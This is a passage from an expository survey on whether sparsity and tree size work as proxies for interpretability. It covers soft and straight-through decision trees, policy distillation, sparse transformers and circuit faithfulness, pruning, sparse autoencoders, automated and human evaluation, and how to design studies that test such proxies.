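If the final model is going to be a tree, researchers can skip the separate network and make the tree itself smooth. An ordinary test sends a case down one branch. A *soft* test splits each case between both branches, and sends the share

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-t)/T}}$$

to the upper one, where x is the feature's value, t the threshold and T a *temperature* that controls how gradual the split is. The prediction is the average over all leaves, weighted by how much of the case reaches each.

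An applicant earns £41,000, and the threshold t is £40,000. Income x is measured in tens of thousands of pounds, so x is 0.1 above t. The leaf for higher incomes gives a 20% risk of default, the other leaf gives 90%, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 50%. The slope is how fast the share changes as x moves relative to t.

| Temperature | Share to the upper branch | Slope | Predicted risk | Decision |
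|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.25 | 53% | Refuse |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 1.97 | 39% | Approve |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005 | 20% | Approve |
| Ordinary test | 100% | 0 | 20% | Approve |

Training minimises the error of the soft tree. To give people something they can follow, the researcher *hardens* the trained tree by sending each case entirely down the branch that had the larger share of it. At a temperature of 1, hardening turns the applicant's refusal into an approval, although no weight or threshold has changed. The accuracy of the soft tree doesn't carry over to the hard one, so researchers should measure the hard tree's accuracy separately.

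Starting with a very low temperature would nearly close the gap, but as the slope of 0.005 shows, only applicants extremely close to the threshold would still affect it. Training would then stall much as it does with ordinary tests. Researchers can start with a high temperature and lower it gradually, but some tests may still end up far from hard.

The gap grows with depth. In a soft tree with four levels, if each test sends 73.1% of a case down the branch a hard tree would choose, only 29% reaches the leaf the hard tree would choose. The other 15 leaves supply the rest of the prediction. To simulate the soft tree exactly, a person would have to work through all 15 tests, compared with four for the hard tree, so its depth is a poor measure of the effort involved.

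Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained soft trees to copy a neural network. Each test in their trees used a weighted sum of all the inputs. To get an ordinary tree, a researcher would have to reduce each sum to a single feature as well as harden the branches. Reducing the sums can change many more predictions than hardening the branches does, because the discarded features may have carried much of the information.

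*GradTree* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) keeps the tree hard throughout training, so it doesn't need to be hardened at the end. Its *straight-through* method makes predictions with ordinary yes/no tests but calculates the gradient as if the tests were soft. The £41,000 applicant would go entirely to the upper branch, while the threshold would still receive the gradient from a soft test. The tree holds a score and a threshold for every feature at every test, so training can adjust all tests together.

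Straight-through training therefore measures the error of the tree people will read, but approximates the gradient with that of a different function. A step meant to reduce the error may change no decision, or may move the threshold past a group of applicants and increase the error. Unlike exact search, it can't prove that its tree is the best. Marton and colleagues report that GradTree outperformed existing methods on benchmarks with two outcomes and was competitive on those with more. These results are evidence about prediction and don't test whether tree form, the proxy assumed from the start, makes a model easier to understand.

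The thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) extends the method to GRANDE, which trains many trees together, and presents this as a trade-off between performance and interpretability. A person could still follow each tree, but a single prediction from 100 trees of depth five could take 500 tests.

### Copying a trained policy into a tree

In reinforcement learning, a robot or game-playing program learns a *policy* by trial and error from rewards. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, or *state*. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) notes that an earlier method for directly training tree policies failed even on cart-pole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. It proposes training a neural network first and then copying it into a tree, a step called *distillation*.

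The obvious way to do this is to record what the network does and fit a tree to it. But once the tree makes a mistake, it may reach states that the network never visited, so nothing in the data shows it how to recover. An algorithm called DAGGER solves this by running the current tree, recording the network's preferred action in every state the tree reaches, and fitting a new tree to all the data so far. The 2018 paper's method, VIPER, adds a weight for each state. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends VIPER to several agents, gives the weight as

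$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and then following the network, and V(s) is the expected total from following the network throughout. The difference between V(s) and the lowest Q(s, a) is the reward lost by taking the worst possible action. If every action is about equally good, the weight is near zero, and the tree doesn't need extra tests to copy the network's choice. VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAGGER's and still achieved perfect reward on the tasks in the paper.

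The weight also only roughly reflects how much reward a mistake loses. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 0 in one state, and 10, 5 and 5 in another. The first state gets a weight of 10 and the second a weight of 5, but choosing the second-best action instead of the best loses only 0.1 in the first state and 5 in the second. Training could therefore use one of the tree's tests to separate two actions that hardly differ in value. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) aims instead for a tree that maximises total reward, whether or not it copies the network's actions. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees, though smaller than DAGGER's, do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

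Fidelity is even harder to interpret for policies than for single predictions. If a tree agrees with its network on 99% of steps and disagreements are independent, it has a 13% chance of matching the network for 200 steps in a row. A single disagreement may be harmless, or it may send a robot into a state it can't recover from. A tree could also disagree on a fifth of all steps and still perform as well as the network, if the actions it chooses on those steps are equally good.

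How much this matters depends on which model is deployed. If the tree replaces the network, it can be judged by its own reward and readability, and any proof that the tree is safe applies to the deployed policy. If the network is deployed and the tree only explains it, perfect reward for the tree is no evidence that the explanation is right, because two policies can succeed for different reasons.

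Later methods relaxed the form of the tree or removed the copying step. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes successors to VIPER such as MoËT, which combines several expert trees, and INTERPRETER, which produces programs based on oblique trees. Both can copy a complicated network with fewer tests per tree, but the reader must then combine several trees or work out weighted sums. SYMPOL (Marton and others, 2024) uses GradTree's approach to train a tree policy directly from rewards, so there is no network policy that the tree must match.

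### When a small tree can approximate a model at all

Fitting a small tree to a model is useful only if some small tree behaves like the model. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study when such a tree exists. They fix a class of simple tests and a target, such as the yes/no decisions of a neural network, and look for the shallowest tree built from those tests whose error is at most ε when cases come from a distribution P. They call a target *interpretable* if, once ε is small enough, a depth limit that depends only on ε holds for every distribution. This definition uses tree depth as a proxy for human understanding.

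Their main example is a disc, where the model answers "yes" inside a circle of radius 1 and "no" outside. It shows three possible situations:

- If the tests can use only the horizontal position, no tree works for every distribution, because it can't distinguish a point inside the disc from one directly above it.
- If the tests can use any straight line, a tree can reach any accuracy. But as the data crowd closer to the circle, it needs more and more lines, so no limit on depth holds for every distribution.
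- If the tests can use any line and no data fall in a thin ring just outside the circle, a polygon that fits within the ring separates the two groups perfectly. The depth then depends only on the width of the ring.

For a ring of width μ, a regular polygon drawn around the circle fits if its number of sides k satisfies

$$\cos(\pi/k) \geq \frac{1}{1+\mu}.$$

A polygon needs 8 sides to fit within a ring of width 0.1, 23 sides for a width of 0.01, and 71 for a width of 0.001. A tree can check the sides in turn, using one test for each. A model with few cases near its boundary is therefore much easier to copy with a tree, even if the boundary is curved.

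Bressan and colleagues prove that these are the only three possibilities whenever the class of tests is not too rich. Tests that compare a single feature from a fixed list with a threshold meet this condition. If the depth needed has a limit that depends only on the accuracy, a single constant depth is enough for every accuracy and every distribution, although the tree itself may differ. The proof uses *boosting*, which combines many weak models into a strong one. If, for every distribution, some shallow tree does better than guessing by a fixed margin, a majority vote over a fixed number of such trees is accurate. Attaching the trees below one another turns the vote into one deeper tree.

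The constant can be far too large for a person. For richer classes of tests, the paper gives an explicit limit,

$$\text{depth} \leq \frac{d}{2\gamma^2}\log\frac{1}{2\varepsilon},$$

when trees of depth d always beat guessing by at least γ. With d = 3, γ = 0.1 and an error of 5%, this allows more than 300 levels. The theorem also gives no method for finding the tree, and the hardness results for small trees still apply.

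A lender with 20 yes/no features is always in the favourable case, because a tree of depth 20 can test every feature and reproduce any model exactly. That tree may have over a million leaves. To learn whether four levels are enough, the lender would have to fit trees of increasing depth to the model's decisions and check their fidelity on applicants left out of the fitting.

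## Using sparsity as a proxy inside large neural networks

A person can read a four-leaf decision tree from start to finish, but not a network with millions of weights, even if most of them are zero. Researchers who use sparsity inside large networks therefore have a more modest aim, usually a readable account of one behaviour. They may not be able to judge whether they have one by counting the non-zero weights in the whole network.

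A small experiment from the AI Safety Research Program in 2020 shows that a network with far more weights can be easier to follow. The researchers trained a network with 26,432 weights to recognise handwritten digits, then *pruned* it, which means they removed most of the weights and retrained the rest. With 2% of its weights left, the network got 90.5% of test digits right, but the researchers learned little from a drawing of its calculation, which had 1,173 connections. In a second version, they pruned only the later layers. This network kept 95% of its weights, got 93.5% right and was, in their own judgement, easier to read. Each unit in the first layer connects directly to the pixels, so they could show its weights as a picture, and the later layers were several times smaller than before.

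In a neural network, a weight is a number that stays fixed after training, and an activation is the value that a unit takes for a particular input. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* defines three properties that people often call sparsity:

- *Weight sparsity*: most of the weights are zero.
- *Activation sparsity*: each feature is active only occasionally.
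- *Circuit sparsity*: most features have no connection to most other features.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts that is enough to reproduce one of its behaviours. Its size can mean the number of *nodes* (its units) or *edges* (the non-zero weights connecting them).

### Training a transformer with sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next token (a word or fragment) of Python code. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero, rather than using an L1 penalty. The share they keep falls gradually over the first half of training. Weights set to zero still get gradients, so a weight can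 come back if its next update is large enough. The researchers also keep only a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

To find circuits, they wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, the search works as follows:

1. Give every node a switch. A node is a neuron or one of the channels through which layers pass information.
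2. If a switch is off, fix that node's activation at its average over the training text.
3. Adjust the switches to reduce the error on the task plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on, using an approximate gradient much like the straight-through method for trees.
4. Keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches a target loss. The usual target is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer.

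At a given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in it responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a part that moves information between tokens, uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

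Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as "only a proxy for interpretability", so they also picked three circuits that looked simple and worked through them by hand, which took about a day each. One circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. They predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and lead the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a low edge count.

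A small circuit can also be hard to find without knowing the task in advance. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace that circuit from the weights alone.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect the method to produce models that compete with the best dense ones. As a partial workaround, they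 trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with a translation between the two at each layer. In early tests, changing an interpretable unit in the sparse model shifted the dense model's output in the expected direction.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

The search for circuits favors those that give correct answers with few nodes, but such a circuit can still work differently from the model it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the method on models trained on simple stories, counting nodes instead of edges. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only some did.

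Drori then searched for a circuit that performs an absurd task. In the real task, the model completes a sentence such as "when Rita went home" with "he" or "she". In the absurd version, the right answer is "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so the absurd one was harder, but the search still produced a small circuit for a behaviour nobody had trained into the model.

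A more realistic failure involved sentences with two names, where the pronoun should match the gender of the first name. Drori searched only on sentences that named one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the circuits they found failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those sentences right. Someone who studied one of these failed circuits would have learned a rule that the model does not follow.

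Part of the trouble comes from a step in the network that rescales activations to a standard size. After the search removes most of the nodes, this step amplifies the few that remain, so a weak signal produces a confident answer. When Drori held the scale at its original value, the search needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. Drori had also set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that using the average would have been more faithful. These results are evidence against the search method, but they don't settle whether training with sparse weights is worthwhile.

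Cross-layer transcoders, which describe a network's layers through sparse features, have a similar weakness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy model whose workings the researchers already knew. The transcoder could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations, which gave the same outputs but hid how the model reached them.

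### Pruning a finished network

Pruning an existing network takes much less compute than training a sparse one, so it would be useful if pruning also made circuits simpler. Zhang tested this in *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), using a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang removed the 70% or 90% of the model's weights that contribute least to the next layer, then *finetuned* the model (trained it a little further) to recover accuracy. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decision about whether a photograph belongs to that class.

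The search is similar to Gao and colleagues' but has safeguards against some of the problems that Drori found. The circuit has to match the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and the rescaling step can't amplify the remaining nodes. Zhang also compares circuits only at the same fidelity, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. The table gives the results for the models finetuned on the correct labels. The last row is calculated from the row above it.

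| | Original model | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit's share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit's share of the remaining weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Circuit's weights per 100 in the original model | 22.8 | 7.3 | 2.5 |

The modularity gap measures how much more cleanly the network's weights divide into groups than the same weights would if placed at random. By this measure, pruning made the network look much more orderly, but its circuits grew. In four pruned models, circuits contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more of the network's 74,160 nodes than in the original model, so a typical circuit gained roughly 400 to 600 nodes on top of about 11,100. Finetuning explains some of this growth. In a separate comparison, an unpruned model given the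 same finetuning had circuits 0.24 points larger than the original's, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58.

Zhang also checked that the circuits contain what each class depends on. Zhang pruned the model without finetuning it, then restored the weights that pruning had removed from a class's original circuit. This undid 93% of the total damage, while restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or random nodes undid at most 42%. For the American alligator class, pruning had lowered accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit's weights brought it back to 92%.

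The finding that circuits grow is less certain for the heavily pruned models. Fixing even a random tenth of their nodes at their average activations removes almost all their accuracy, so the search may have to keep extra nodes just to preserve accuracy. When Zhang replaced the averages with activations from other images, in a test on 20 classes, the circuits of a model with 70% of its weights removed were still larger than the original model's, but those of a model with 90% removed showed no clear difference. None of the alternative settings gave a clear decrease in circuit size.

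#### Why edges and nodes disagree

Pruning would greatly reduce the number of weights in a circuit even if its nodes stayed exactly the same. Removing 70% of all weights would cut a circuit's weights by a factor of 3.3, and removing 90% would cut them by a factor of 10. The reductions in the last row of the table, by factors of about 3 and 9, are therefore weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Suppose a circuit has ten nodes in one layer, each connected to all ten in the next, for a total of 20 nodes and 100 edges. If pruning removes 90 of the edges, 10 remain, but a reader still has 20 nodes to understand.

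Zhang counts nodes because they are "the units a reader must interpret". That is reasonable for a reader who has to say what each part represents. But a reader who wants to know how a single node gets its value has to follow its incoming edges, and may find the pruned network easier. Neither reader would understand much of a circuit with more than 11,000 nodes.

Gao and colleagues also counted edges to get their 16-fold reduction, so some of it could be due simply to their sparse models having fewer weights to count. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on most tasks.

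Zhang suggests that the timing of the sparsity matters too. A model that has few connections for most of its training has to organise its calculation around them. Pruning removes weights from a calculation that developed with all of them available, and nothing in Zhang's methods favours keeping each class's weights separate. To test this explanation, researchers would need to train the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start. The existing studies also differ in their data, tasks and degree of sparsity.

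#### Moderate and heavy pruning

The amount of pruning may also matter. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, pruned an image classifier in steps, retraining it each time, until 70% of its weights were gone. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%. They examined *saliency maps*, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction, and used an automatic method to extract the visual concepts behind one class, parachutes.

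With 10% to 20% of the weights removed, the maps were more concentrated on a few pixels, and the main concepts, such as bright canopies against the sky, were still recognisable. From 30% onwards, the concepts increasingly mixed parachutes with water, folds of fabric and unrelated textures. At 70%, most of them were mixed or irrelevant, although accuracy had only fallen from 84.2% before pruning to 84.0%.

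The measures also gave conflicting results. For one type of saliency map, faithfulness (how much the model's accuracy drops when the researchers remove the marked pixels) was best at 50% to 70% pruning, where the concepts were least coherent. The evidence that moderate pruning helps and heavy pruning hurts comes from Suwal and colleagues' own inspection of the concepts for one class.

### Sparse autoencoders and absorbed features

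Researchers can also leave a network's weights alone and look for a sparser description of its activations. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, possibly because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard version:

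$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D,$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1.$$

Here x is the list of activations, h holds the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors. The second is an L1 penalty on the feature strengths, which favours using few features to describe each input. Another common version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K strongest features for each input.

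This loss doesn't measure whether a feature corresponds to a concept people have. Sparsity may not even distinguish the autoencoder's features from the original neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

The pressure for sparsity can also distort features. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes *feature absorption*, which happens when one concept implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" by a direction s and "is the word short" by a direction t, where s and t are perpendicular and have length 1. Its activation is s for most words that start with S, and s + t for "short".

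An autoencoder could learn one feature for each concept, with both active for "short". Alternatively, it could give the "short" feature the combined direction (s + t)/√2 and switch the S feature off for that word. It would reconstruct every word perfectly either way.

| Input | Separate features: number active, L1 | Absorbed feature: number active, L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Another word that starts with S | 1, 1.00 | 1, 1.00 |
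| "short" | 2, 2.00 | 1, 1.41 |

The absorbed version has the lower loss, so training favours it. If 25 words in 100 start with S and five of those are "short", the absorbed version needs 25 feature activations in total and the separate version needs 30. The autoencoder can easily produce this pattern with an S feature that responds to the direction s − t, since its value is 1 for the other S words and exactly 0 for "short".

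*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of a feature that is active on 95% of words starting with S but misses an arbitrary 5%. A person who looked at examples of such a feature would label it "starts with S", then wrongly expect it to be active on a missed word such as "short". These gaps matter to an auditor who uses a feature as an alarm. In an example from *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), the autoencoder learns one feature for India and another for Asia except India. An auditor who used the second feature to search for text about Asia would miss text about India.

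A strong enough penalty can also make an autoencoder drop distinctions altogether. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this slightly different case, in which a family of concepts such as apple, banana and pear collapses into one shared direction for fruit. They penalise the number of active features instead of their L1. With k members of the family active, separate features cost kλ. A single shared feature costs λ but loses what is particular to each member, which adds an error of kα², where α measures how far each member differs from the family. The shared feature is cheaper when

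$$\lambda > \alpha^2\,\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

For three fruits with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. In all 30 settings tested on artificial data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted value. The sparsity penalty can therefore remove distinctions that a reader wants.

### Scores from language models

An autoencoder can have many thousands of features, so researchers usually ask a language model to judge them. In the *automated interpretability score* that *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* describes, the language model first sees text on which a feature is active and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict whether the feature will be active on M new pieces of text:

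$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m],$$

where $y_m$ records whether the feature was active and $\hat{y}_m$ is the prediction. This resembles a simulatability test with a language model in place of the participant. It is not very sensitive to absorption. If half of the test texts contain a word that starts with S, and the S feature misses 5% of those words, the description "starts with S" still scores 97.5%.

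By scores from language models, sparser descriptions often do better, but the effect depends on the type of autoencoder:

- *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the average score for TopK features fell from over 4.0 with 48 active features per input to about 3.7 with 72. Its own design, which draws on several layers of the network, stayed above 4.4 throughout.
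- *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) finds that TopK autoencoders with 128 active features tend to score lower than those with 32. When the researchers trained a single autoencoder to work at every level up to 128, the scores at 32 and 128 were almost identical.
- *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines several autoencoders, which raises the total number of active features. It concludes from language-model scores that this total is "not a reliable proxy" for interpretability in such combinations.

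So the number of active features does not limit the score in every design. Sparsity in a different part of the autoencoder can even lower the score. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) holds the number of active features at 64 and restricts how many weights each feature can use. Two language models could name all 25 sampled features from an ordinary autoencoder, 24 of 25 from a moderately restricted one, and 21 of 25 from the most restricted one. With samples this small, only the drop to 21 deserves much attention.

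Weight-sparse transformers do well on a similar test. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of their non-zero weights have an explanation that holds across the training data, a far larger fraction than in dense models. But a language model writes the explanations here too, as *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes.

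Some interpretability scores cannot serve as evidence about sparsity because they directly reward it. *CE-Bench* (2025) subtracts a penalty for the number of active features, with the penalty's size chosen to match existing scores, so a sparser autoencoder gets a higher score partly by definition. Scores are also hard to compare across papers. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automated scores to choices in the scoring pipeline, which makes a difference of a few tenths of a point between two papers hard to interpret.

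### Tests on people

Several studies have compared language models with human judges, and their results depend on the question asked. In *C²R* (2026), three people described 30 features and predicted when they would be active, making 450 predictions each. The language model's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, and the correlation between their scores was 0.74. The features came from autoencoders at five levels of sparsity, but the comparison only checked the language model as a judge and did not test whether people found sparser features easier to understand.

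Agreement was much lower on whether a feature really represented a psychological concept. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model accepted 286 of 723 candidates, about twice as many as the 138 accepted by a panel of three psychologists. The two sets shared 103 features. The model therefore found about three-quarters of the features that the experts accepted, but the experts rejected almost two-thirds of those that the model accepted.

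*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which 32 volunteers tried to tell whether a sample of an AI system's behaviour came from early or late in its training. Most of the hints based on sparse autoencoder features made the volunteers more accurate, while most of those that a language model wrote without such features did not. This suggests that people can use sparse features, but it does not show that sparsity made the features useful, because the experiment did not vary the number of active features.

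#### What makes a visual feature easy to understand

The largest of these human studies, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), compared features from six vision models using about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where, and an artificial image made to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. Others described the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions matched the images and one another.

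The researchers introduced a clicking task to replace an older test, in which people chose which of two new images activated a feature, because participants could guess by elimination in the older test. When the researchers swapped the helpful examples for nearly uninformative ones, people should have been right half the time, but they were right 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another. Adjusting for this reversed the two models' ranking. In the clicking task, a score of 50 corresponds to chance for every model.

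A model trained on labelled photographs scored 86. The four *foundation models*, which learn from broader data for many uses, scored between 71 and 80. Every autoencoder had 38 active features at each position in an image, so the number of active features cannot explain these differences, but two other properties correlated with them.

The first was *locality*, how much a feature's heatmap concentrates on a small part of the image. The researchers measured it with the Hoyer index, which is 0 for a uniform heatmap and 1 if everything falls on a single pixel. For a heatmap of 100 pixels in which m pixels are equally active and the others are zero, the index is (10 − √m)/9, so it is 0.56 when the active pixels cover a quarter of the image. Across the six models, average locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with clicking scores, 0.99 with how well descriptions fitted the images, and 0.82 with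 how well people's descriptions agreed. Locality is a kind of sparsity measured over the pixels in a heatmap instead of the features in a dictionary.

The second was *semantic alignment*, meaning whether the model groups things into broad categories as people do. On one set of human similarity judgements, it correlated with the three measures at 0.84 to 0.85. On another set, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.71 and not statistically significant. Agreement with people about finer visual similarities did not predict interpretability.

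Colin and colleagues report 27 correlations for the properties they examined, each based on six models, which is very few for a correlation. One or two would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Only the correlation between locality and well-fitting descriptions would survive a strict correction for the number of tests. The researchers also didn't vary locality within a single model, so another difference in how the models were trained could explain the result. To test sparsity as a proxy directly, they could train autoencoders with different values of K on the same model and repeat the clicking task.

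Participants' confidence poorly reflected how well they understood a feature. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, one of the foundation models, but did worst on them in the clicking task and agreed least about what the features represented.

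## Testing a proxy on people before and after optimising it

To find out whether a proxy tracks understanding, a researcher has to vary the proxy, hold everything else about the model fixed, and see how well people do. Suppose the lender wants to know whether leaf count predicts how well its loan officers can simulate a tree. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the task. Here, officers read a tree and an applicant's details and work out the tree's decision.
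2. Build trees that are equally accurate but have different numbers of leaves.
3. Recruit loan officers, or people as similar to them as possible, and assign the trees at random.
4. Record how long each answer takes and whether it is correct, and ask for opinions separately.
5. Before collecting any data, register the hypothesis, the analysis and the rules for excluding participants.
6. Search for the best tree by the proxy, then test that tree on new participants.

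Building the trees takes the most care, because trees with more leaves usually have longer paths, use more features and fit the data better. An algorithm that lists near-optimal trees can give the lender hundreds of candidates with almost the same accuracy. From these, the lender can pick pairs of trees, one with four leaves and one with eight, that use the same features and have similar average path lengths. It needs several pairs, because with only one, a single confusing split in either tree could account for the whole difference, however many officers take part.

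When participants see a simple stand-in for a complicated model, such as a tree fitted to a neural network, the researcher should first check the stand-in's fidelity to the model. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, finds that most experiments on people lack a thorough fidelity check and may therefore measure only a placebo effect.

The lender's own data scientists would be poor substitutes for its officers, given how much better experts did than students in the animal survey. The study should record response times as well as correct answers, because complexity slowed people down in the decision-set experiments without making them less accurate. Registering the analysis matters because four proxies and three outcomes give twelve possible comparisons. If none of the proxies had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one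 "significant" result at the 5% level would be about 46%.

### How many participants a test needs

Suppose the lender expects officers to answer 80% of questions correctly with four-leaf trees and 70% with eight-leaf trees. If each officer answers one question, the number needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16 + 0.21)}{0.01} \approx 290.$$

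The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance. The 0.84 gives the study 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To detect a difference between 80% and 75%, the lender would need about 1,090 officers per group. Exclusions raise the number to recruit. The 2019 decision-set experiments kept 41% of participants, and at that rate the lender would have to recruit about 710 people to end up with 290.

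The lender can test fewer people by asking better questions. When the only possible answers are "approve" and "refuse", people who can't do the task still guess correctly about half the time, so scores of 80% and 70% mean that only 60% and 40% can do it. Asking which leaf the applicant reaches makes lucky guesses much rarer. If guessing never worked, detecting the difference between 60% and 40% would take only about 95 people per group.

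Asking each officer several questions also helps, but the benefit isn't proportional to the number of questions, because someone who misreads one path will probably misread others. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.3, asking each officer ten questions instead of one reduces the number of officers needed per group from 290 to about 107.

### Why the optimised model needs its own test

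Suppose the first study finds a correlation of 0.6 between the proxy and people's scores, with higher values better on both. The lender then trains 200 equally accurate trees and picks the one with the best proxy score. If the two scores are jointly normal, the chosen tree will on average be 2.75 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy. Its expected human score is 0.6 times that, or 1.65 standard deviations above the mean. The tree scored highest on the proxy partly because it is easy to understand and partly because of features of the proxy unrelated to understanding.

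The gap widens as the search gets larger:

| Models searched | Winner's proxy score | Winner's expected human score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1.65 | 1.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.92 | 1.95 |

This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is mild because a larger search still improves the human score, though by less than the proxy indicates.

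The loss can be much worse when the scores are not jointly normal. The relationship between the proxy and human scores may be nonlinear, so that cutting a tree from twenty leaves to five helps people, but cutting it to two forces the algorithm to combine several conditions in one test. The proxy's errors may also have heavier tails than the human scores, so the most extreme proxy scores are mostly error. And the search may reach models unlike any in the first study. If one of the 200 candidates combines twelve fields into a single "risk score", it barely affects the correlation across all 200, but it ranks first for having the fewest features. The first study can't rule this out, because it was run before anyone optimised the proxy.

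One remedy that needs little testing is to use the proxy only to draw up a shortlist. If the lender tested the proxy's ten top-ranked trees on people, the best of the ten would have an expected human score of about 2.5, compared with 1.65 for the proxy's first choice and 2.75 for the best of all 200. These figures assume the tests measure understanding without error. Real tests are noisy, so part of the winning tree's score will be due to luck, and the lender should test that tree again on new people before reporting its score.

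### Putting people inside the search

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, went further and let people's response times guide the search itself. They looked for a model that predicts well and that people can simulate quickly. Accuracy is cheap to calculate and response time is expensive to measure, so they dealt with accuracy first:

1. Train many models with randomly varied settings and consider only those above an accuracy threshold. For each of three datasets they trained 500 decision trees, with thresholds of 80% for census records, 95% for mushrooms and 90% for artificial data.
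2. Ask a group of people to work out one tree's predictions for eight cases, and take their average time.
3. Use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates a value and its uncertainty from similar examples, to predict the response time for every untested tree. Two trees count as similar if they rely on the same features to a similar degree.
4. Subtract the uncertainty from each predicted time, test the tree with the lowest result, and repeat.

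Subtracting the uncertainty from the predicted time steers the search towards unfamiliar trees. If one tree has a predicted time of 20 seconds, give or take 2, and another has 22 seconds, give or take 6, the results are 18 and 16. People therefore see the second tree next, because it could be much faster even though its predicted time is longer.

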